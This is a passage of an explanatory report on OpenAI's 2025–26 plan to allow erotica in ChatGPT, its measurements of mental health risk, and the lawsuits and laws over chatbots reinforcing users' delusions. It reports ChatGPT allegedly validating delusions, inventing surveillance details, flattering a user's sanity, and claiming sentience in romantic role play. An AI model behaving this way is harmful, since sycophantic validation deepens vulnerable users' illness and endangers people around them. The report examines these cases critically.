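On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company's progress on mental health would let it relax other restrictions on ChatGPT. OpenAI published its measurements of that progress thirteen days later.

404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes Altman's post on X, in which he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes his statement in the same post that OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

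He promised two changes. The first, according to Maginative's *OpenAI to Ease ChatGPT Safety Restrictions, Add Adult Content for Verified Users*, was a more human-like personality, due within weeks. The second, due in December, was erotica for verified adults, which soon became known as "adult mode".

Nearly all the attention went to the erotica, and Altman posted a clarification the next day. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, he wrote that the new freedoms wouldn't apply "across the board", that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users, and that it had no plan to change its strict mental health policies. He also wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and 404 Media quotes him comparing its approach with the boundaries society sets for R-rated films.

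### The argument in steps

Altman's argument for allowing erotica needs three premises:

1. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT because of serious mental health risks.
2. OpenAI has mitigated those risks and has new tools for dealing with them.
3. Erotica poses no other serious risk to adults, and allowing it won't bring the old risks back.

If all three premises are true, OpenAI can safely allow erotica for verified adults. Altman didn't state the third, but the conclusion depends on it. A good blood pressure reading on medication doesn't show that the patient can safely stop taking it.

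The first premise is plausible for the restrictions of 2025, but the ban on erotica is older. Steven Adler, who had analysed Allan Brooks's transcript, led product safety at OpenAI when it introduced the ban, and he described its origin in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. In spring 2021, his team found that a customer's text-based role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's models, kept producing sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Sometimes the AI introduced these themes itself. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd.

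After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses. Adler writes that the company worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself, and had no tools to manage erotic use safely. So mental health was a reason for the ban, but the concern was attachment, and the ban came four years before the reports of delusional spirals.

OpenAI was also considering ending the ban well before it could cite any improvement on delusions. In May 2024 it wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica and other explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The mental health improvements of October 2025 were therefore at most one reason for the change.

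### Whether OpenAI had mitigated the risk

OpenAI deployed its improved GPT-5 on 3 October, so it had at most eleven days of live data when Altman wrote his post. The figures it published on 27 October show a 65–80% drop in unwanted responses, which supports his claim if "mitigate" means "reduce". But Altman also wrote "safely", and OpenAI gave no failure rate that would let readers judge how much risk remained.

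Besides the roughly half a million weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million had a potentially unhealthy bond with the chatbot, Platformer calculated from OpenAI's percentages. Paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, and those who did presumably included many of the people most attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI routed some of their sensitive messages to a safer model but hadn't published how many.

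The "new tools" are harder to assess because Altman didn't list them. The Nightly's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift* interpreted them as the safety features and parental controls from the previous month. Parental controls may help a 15-year-old, but they would not have helped Brooks, who was 47.

Adler's main objection was that Altman had offered little evidence. Later that month, OpenAI released figures on how common these problems were. Adler called them a small step and pointed out, in wording quoted by Deepfake Watch, that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

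He was right about the share of users showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning, for which OpenAI gave only a single estimate. But OpenAI did compare the quality of the new model's replies with that of older models. Better replies should eventually mean fewer users showing these signs, and monthly estimates might have shown whether this was happening, although changes in ChatGPT's user base or OpenAI's detection tools could also affect the estimates.

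Adler proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety issues. Georgetown Law (2025) similarly complained that OpenAI hadn't committed to updating its figures regularly. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to publish only when the numbers are good.

The personality change was an early sign that the improvement might be fragile. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as warmer by default, and the model failed the fixed mental health test at about double the rate of the October GPT-5. Nobody has shown that the warmth caused this, and live tests tentatively pointed the other way. Still, the October result did not guarantee that the next model would do as well, let alone one that wrote erotica.

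The second premise looks stronger a year later. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that Transluce's research showed GPT-5.6 Sol reinforced possible delusions less often and did less to make users dependent on it. This evidence is independent and covers attachment as well as delusion, but it couldn't have justified a claim about the models of October 2025, because GPT-5.6 Sol didn't exist yet.

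### Whether the measurements apply to erotica

OpenAI's October figures covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, but not sexual conversations. A low failure rate on delusions shows that the model can decline to confirm that newscasters are reading someone's mind, but it doesn't show whether the model can play someone's lover every night for six months without making that person more isolated.

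Emotional reliance is the closest of the three, and clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers in this area from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that such answers had fallen by about 80% in live traffic compared with the August version. But OpenAI had trained the model to point people towards human company, and the model wasn't supposed to engage in erotica. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to add to what others give them, "not replace them". An erotic companion would have a different purpose, so OpenAI would have needed to test it separately.

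A lower failure rate can also leave the total harm unchanged if the number of risky conversations grows. After an 80% reduction, conversations with heavily attached users produce a fifth as many failures as before. If adult mode then made such conversations five times as common, the total number of failures would return to its earlier level (0.2 × 5 = 1), even if the replies got no worse. OpenAI's October figures provide no basis for predicting that growth.

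The risk depends largely on what "erotica" means. A love scene written for a novelist is about two characters, and there is little reason to connect it with delusions or attachment. In erotic role play, the chatbot writes as the user's partner, and the logs that Moore and colleagues studied give some reason for concern. After users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, and the conversations tended to last more than twice as long. Those users had all come to harm, so the pattern may be much weaker among people who know they are reading fiction. Still, reminders every few lines that the chatbot has no feelings would make role play a poor product, so a developer would be tempted to leave them out.

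Mania is more directly linked to adult mode. A raised sex drive and sexual risk-taking are common symptoms, so people in a manic episode are probably more likely than others to use it. A chatbot that writes as a lover could also repeatedly give someone with an erotomanic delusion what seems to them like new proof.

Altman answered that OpenAI would treat people in crisis differently, which requires OpenAI to recognise them during erotic conversations. "You are the only one who really exists" may be a symptom or a line in a story. Moore and colleagues excluded most sexual role play from their definition of delusional thinking because the statements in it usually aren't sincere. A detector with the same exclusion would miss delusions in the conversations where OpenAI would need to find them, and one without it would raise many false alarms.

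### The case for relaxing the rules

A good case for allowing erotica can be made without Altman's inference. Adults may buy erotic novels and watch explicit films without proving that they are mentally well. Some buyers are surely manic or lonely, but most societies accept this because the alternative is to let sellers decide what adults may read. On this view, anyone who wants to forbid erotica has to show that it causes serious harm, and OpenAI doesn't have to prove it harmless. The mental-health improvements then matter only because they weaken one objection.

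The restrictions also affect a huge number of people to protect a small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% of suicidal planning and 0.15% of heightened attachment. Even with no overlap, these groups would total 0.37%, so more than 99.6% of users showed none of these signs in a given week. A ban deprives romance writers, couples looking for ideas and disabled people with few chances of intimacy of something valuable. If OpenAI can identify most of the people at risk, it is fairer to restrict the chatbot for them than for everybody.

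A ban by one company doesn't remove the demand for sexual content, which Fortune (2025) reported has been a top draw for AI tools since 2022. People who can't get it from ChatGPT can go to companies with fewer clinicians and weaker safeguards. OpenAI could argue that a user in a spiral is better off with its model than with Grok, given how Grok answered Lee in Nicholls and colleagues' tests.

Restrictions can also hurt people. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play, and the share of posts about it that were negative rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which had a cooler tone, in August 2025, the share for ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%.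 About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Reddit users aren't typical, and the researchers had only the wording of posts to go on, without diagnoses. De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself and thinks it can give people a sense of security.

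However, the study also supports caution. The Replika users were in distress because a company had offered them an erotic companion and then withdrawn it. If OpenAI launched adult mode and later found it harmful, it would have to either let the harm continue or put its users through the same loss. If it waited a year for evidence, people who want erotica would go that year without getting it from ChatGPT, which is a smaller and more evenly spread loss.

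Age checks are meant to protect minors without limiting what adults can do. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version unless the system identified a user as an adult with enough confidence, and adults could prove their age to unlock more. The principle is reasonable, and shops and cinemas follow it too. But Brooks, Ms. A and Alex Taylor were all adults, so even a perfect age check would have given them access to the adult version.

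### What critics and OpenAI's advisers objected to

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, objected to the plan's mental health risks, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Responds To AI Porn On ChatGPT*. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents and schools would lose trust (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). An opinion piece in The Next Web (2026) argued that the long-term effects of such a product were still unknown, and that the principle of treating adults like adults "conflates autonomy with safety". This last point identifies the weakness in Altman's wording, because freedom can justify letting adults take a risk without showing that the risk is small.

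Critics also suspected a commercial motive. In August 2025 an interviewer had asked Altman to name a decision in which OpenAI had not put growth first. He said that it hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet, and agreed with the interviewer that doing so would probably increase the time people spent in the app. A profitable feature may still be safe, but Altman's example is a good reason to seek evidence of safety from someone with less to gain.

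OpenAI's advisers were at least as critical as the outsiders. The company had announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI hours before Altman's post, which also surprised his own staff. When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

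The Journal reported that employees had warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the loss of real relationships. None of these is a delusion, so OpenAI could have eliminated its delusion failures without addressing them. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, had also raised concerns and lost her job soon afterwards, according to TechRadar. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to her concerns, and she disputes the reason it gave.

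The advisers didn't have data on the effects of ChatGPT erotica either, since the product didn't exist. They based their objection on their expertise and on cases of users becoming attached to chatbots without erotica. But OpenAI was the one claiming the change was safe, and it had set up the council to advise on this kind of question.

OpenAI's age prediction errors supported their warning about minors. At one point, the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The 12 million figure is a worst case, because it would apply only if OpenAI let age prediction alone unlock erotica. Altman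 had promised erotica to "verified" adults, and requiring an identity document would have stopped many of those minors.

Problems with the age checks persisted. In October 2026 the American nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados*. Accounts registered to adults didn't switch to the teenage version over several days, even after the testers told ChatGPT that the user was younger. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role play, however. OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its protections work in practice.

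### What became of adult mode

OpenAI missed its December 2025 date for adult mode and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users". The company told the Wall Street Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time", as Futurism reported. At that stage OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video.

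On 26 March 2026 OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any product decision, according to The Next Web (2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that hard data on those effects was lacking.

The Financial Times reported other reasons for shelving the chatbot. Staff asked whether it fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the risk to the company's reputation outweighed the likely income, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report. OpenAI was also cutting side projects and closed its Sora video app in the same week. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI struggled to train models that had previously avoided erotica to write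 it, and to keep out illegal material such as incest and bestiality.

The plan was still on hold in September 2026, when the Brazilian article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that it had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotica remained. OpenAI instead launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026), which reviews the company's changes up to mid-November, calls the teen version the most notable change and doesn't mention an adult mode.

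OpenAI may have shelved adult mode mainly for business reasons. But it said it wanted to study the effects first, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim five months earlier that it could already relax the restrictions safely. The missing research concerned the third premise, about erotica and attachment, and research on delusions could not have replaced it.

### Evidence that would have justified the claim

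To support the second premise in October 2025, OpenAI could have published failure rates for the same kinds of live conversation over several months, measured the same way each time. It could also have stated in advance what rate it would consider low enough. Readers could then have judged whether the word "safely" was justified.

Supporting the third premise required testing the relaxed model. OpenAI already had conversations on psychosis, mania and emotional reliance that it could have run on a version of GPT-5 allowed to write erotica. If that version had scored as well as the restricted one, there would have been much less reason to worry that erotica would undo the improvements. The tests should also have included long erotic conversations in which the user gradually becomes manic or starts to believe the chatbot loves them. For age checks, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human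 Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* recommends rigorous testing by both OpenAI and external auditors.

Tests with prepared conversations can't show how months of use affect people, so OpenAI would also have needed a trial. It could have invited verified adults who wanted the erotica feature, given it to a random half of them, and compared the two groups' sleep, hours of use, contact with other people and signs of attachment. If 0.15% of the group without erotica showed heightened attachment in a given week, the usual formula gives about 112,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.20%. That is a big trial by medical standards, but the two groups together would have been only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

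## Lawsuits and legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their rules on delusions voluntarily. Since late 2025, people who blame ChatGPT for reinforcing a delusion have argued in court that existing laws on product liability, negligence and unfair business practices already require developers to protect users from this. The courts have not yet decided whether they do.

### The delusion suits

On 6 November 2025 Allan Brooks sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and the families of four people who had died by suicide filed similar suits the same day. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in all seven suits claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

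In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the petition by the plaintiffs' lawyers to have the cases heard together lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in every case. That isn't a recognised diagnosis, and the lawyers even used the phrase for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents' earlier suit is about suicide. The petition is therefore little help in working out which plaintiffs were delusional.

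Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, according to Fortune. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleges, in passages quoted by Inside Investigator, that ChatGPT agreed that assassination attempts against Soelberg were real and supplied "imaginary technical details" of government surveillance. If these allegations are accurate, ChatGPT did almost exactly what OpenAI now forbids in its newscaster example.

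In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleged that the company had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and that she had been a victim of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces much of her complaint. The former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, allegedly came to believe that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. When his loved ones urged him to see a professional, GPT-4o allegedly rated him a "level 10 in sanity".

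Doe also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man in August 2025 and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, he then wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, claiming to be working on 215 scientific papers at once. Doe reported him in November. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. If her account is right, OpenAI had much better evidence than an automated flag, because his messages and her report showed a man in obvious trouble.

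Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued on 1 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, he alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ even though he had repeatedly told it about his medication. He later attempted suicide. His case raises the question of whether a developer owes more care to a user who has disclosed a diagnosis.

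More suits followed in the autumn. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with "AI-induced psychosis", according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). Like Ms. A, Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one.

Berg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Murder Plot* that in November a North Carolina man alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him. Prosecutors had dropped an attempted-murder case against her in April for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A court would have to decide whether her belief about him was false before it could find that ChatGPT had reinforced a delusion.

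### The legal theories

Brooks, Irwin and Doe all combine the same four claims.

| Claim | Argument against OpenAI | Difficulty in a delusion case |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Sycophancy, memory and a human-like manner made GPT-4o unreasonably dangerous | Separating the design's effect from illness, drugs or lack of sleep |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew of the danger and didn't tell users | A deluded person may ignore a warning |
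| Negligence | OpenAI designed the chatbot, or warned about it, without reasonable care | Deciding what was reasonable before OpenAI had a rule on delusions |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful or unfair | Private plaintiffs can win a court order or their money back, but not damages |

California law makes a design defect easier to prove. The plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

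The plaintiff also only has to prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor, not that it was the only cause. This matters because the medical evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis is better than the evidence that they trigger it. The petition alleges that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but a plaintiff like Lines could win if he proved only that ChatGPT had made an existing illness substantially worse.

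### The coordinated proceeding

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination, which by then covered twelve suits, and paused them all until a single trial judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the petition, while the Raines and the bank that represents Adams's estate had opposed it. Coordination saves the two sides from questioning the same witnesses and arguing the same motions in each suit, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case.

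The proceeding has since grown. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* reports 19 suits, and the lawyers for Hill and Works expect their cases to join.

Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that case because of the state suit over the death of Soelberg's mother. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. Neither his ruling nor Murphy's order addressed whether OpenAI is liable.

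### The defences

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict product liability applies to products, so if the court accepts this description, the plaintiffs would lose some of their strongest claims and have to rely more on negligence.

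A federal court in Florida rejected a similar argument in 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, and she wasn't prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. But she was ruling only on whether the case could go ahead, and the parties later settled before trial.

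AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because they write their own replies, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube on that basis in June 2026. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content. Meta expects the ruling to be overturned on appeal.

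The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot that affirms delusions than to an endless feed. An endless feed can harm someone whatever is in it, but the complaint about GPT-4o is that it told a man he was under surveillance. The plaintiffs have to argue that GPT-4o's design caused it to say this.

OpenAI could also dispute causation and injury. In the Raine case, it blamed the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT. That argument would be harder to make against Brooks, who mostly asked about mathematics and believed the answers. The nature of his injury may be a bigger obstacle for him. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a gambling case in which a federal court held that New York's product liability law requires physical injury. If California's courts took the same view, a plaintiff whose main injury was the delusion would struggle.

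The main question in Doe's case may be whether OpenAI had a duty to protect someone who wasn't the user. California's Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI argues that this standard shouldn't apply to it, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). It made that argument in lawsuits over a mass shooting, but Doe's lawyers will probably face it too. Therapists have usually met their patients, whereas OpenAI had never met Doe's former boyfriend, although by her account it had his chat logs, his pleas for help and a warning from his victim.

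### Published rules as evidence

Either side in a lawsuit can cite a developer's published rules. OpenAI responded to Lines's suit by saying it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and works closely with clinicians. The Model Spec and the clinicians' ratings support this claim. But Lines was talking to GPT-4o in 2025, and good training in 2026 doesn't prove that OpenAI took reasonable care a year earlier.

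Plaintiffs can present the same rule as proof that a safer chatbot was possible, but whether a jury may hear this depends on the court and the claim. OpenAI added delusions to the Model Spec in October 2025, five months after Brooks's spiral. In California's courts, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this limit doesn't apply to strict product liability. Federal courts exclude such evidence for both kinds of claim unless the company denies that a safer design was feasible. Brooks may therefore be able to rely on the October rule for his design claim, while Soelberg's estate, which is in federal court, probably can't.

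Courts exclude evidence of later repairs because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Developers might similarly hesitate to publish detailed rules, because plaintiffs could quote them in lawsuits.

The limit doesn't cover what OpenAI wrote before the harm. On 2 May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health. Plaintiffs whose delusions developed after that date can argue that the company knew of the danger, though OpenAI can reply that it had already withdrawn the faulty update.

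Published rules can also look like promises to consumers. If OpenAI says its models don't affirm delusions but they do, a state could call the statement misleading. OpenAI has some protection because it warned in the Model Spec that its deployed models didn't yet fully follow the document. Altman included no such caveat in October 2025 when he claimed that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues.

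Doe has asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to implement safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs, which would come close to making the rule a legal duty. The judge would have to define a violation, which would be difficult because even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about replies. An order limited to flagrant cases, such as inventing evidence of surveillance, would be much easier to enforce.

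Other demands could conflict with OpenAI's rule. Lines wants ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically, but the Model Spec prohibits the model from ever quitting a conversation about mental health. If the demand were met, a user in Lines's position would lose contact with ChatGPT when he mentioned suicide.

### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". California's attorney general was not among them.

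They define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". Unlike the clinical term, this definition applies to the chatbot's text, and it includes even a wrong train time. It might also cover the true but one-sided replies that Chandra and colleagues modelled, since those are likely to mislead. Their definition of sycophancy includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which is wording from OpenAI's post of 2 May.

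The attorneys general asked the companies to:

- adopt policies on both kinds of output
- test models for safety and let third parties audit them
- warn users, and have a procedure for recalling harmful models
- separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs

MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes the last two requests. The definition of "delusional" is so broad that notifying everyone exposed could mean writing to nearly every user. A company could reasonably notify only people whose conversations had reinforced a dangerous belief, but it would first have to identify them.

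According to the letter, existing state laws require companies to warn of risks and avoid marketing defective products (Fox Rothschild, 2025), and failing to add safeguards might break those laws. The letter gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026) reported that a group of states was requesting information from the company, which said it was cooperating. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety and created a public nuisance. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, but that doesn't prove the letter led to the suits. No court has ruled on the allegations.

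### What the statutes cover

Two early American laws on companion chatbots concern self-harm and do not mention delusion, psychosis or mania. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. A company could comply with either law while its chatbot told a user that he had broken the laws of physics. Such a protocol would have applied to Lines only after several weeks of alleged delusion, when he first wrote about ending his life.

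Both laws also require notices that the chatbot isn't human. The notices could help someone who has mistaken the chatbot for a person, but a user who believes a conscious being is trapped inside ChatGPT already knows that ChatGPT is software.

An August 2025 Illinois law restricts the use of AI to provide therapy. It regulates who may treat people with psychosis but does not set rules for how general chatbots should respond to them.

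China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that providers assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final wording may differ from the draft.

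The draft had no provision on delusion, but its other provisions would have covered some deluded users. Someone terrified of surveillance could count as showing extreme emotion. Providers would also have had to encourage users to seek help if they showed tendencies that seriously threatened their health or property, which could cover a manic person about to spend their savings. A calm user who believed they had found a world-changing formula would probably not have been covered unless the provider judged them to be addicted.
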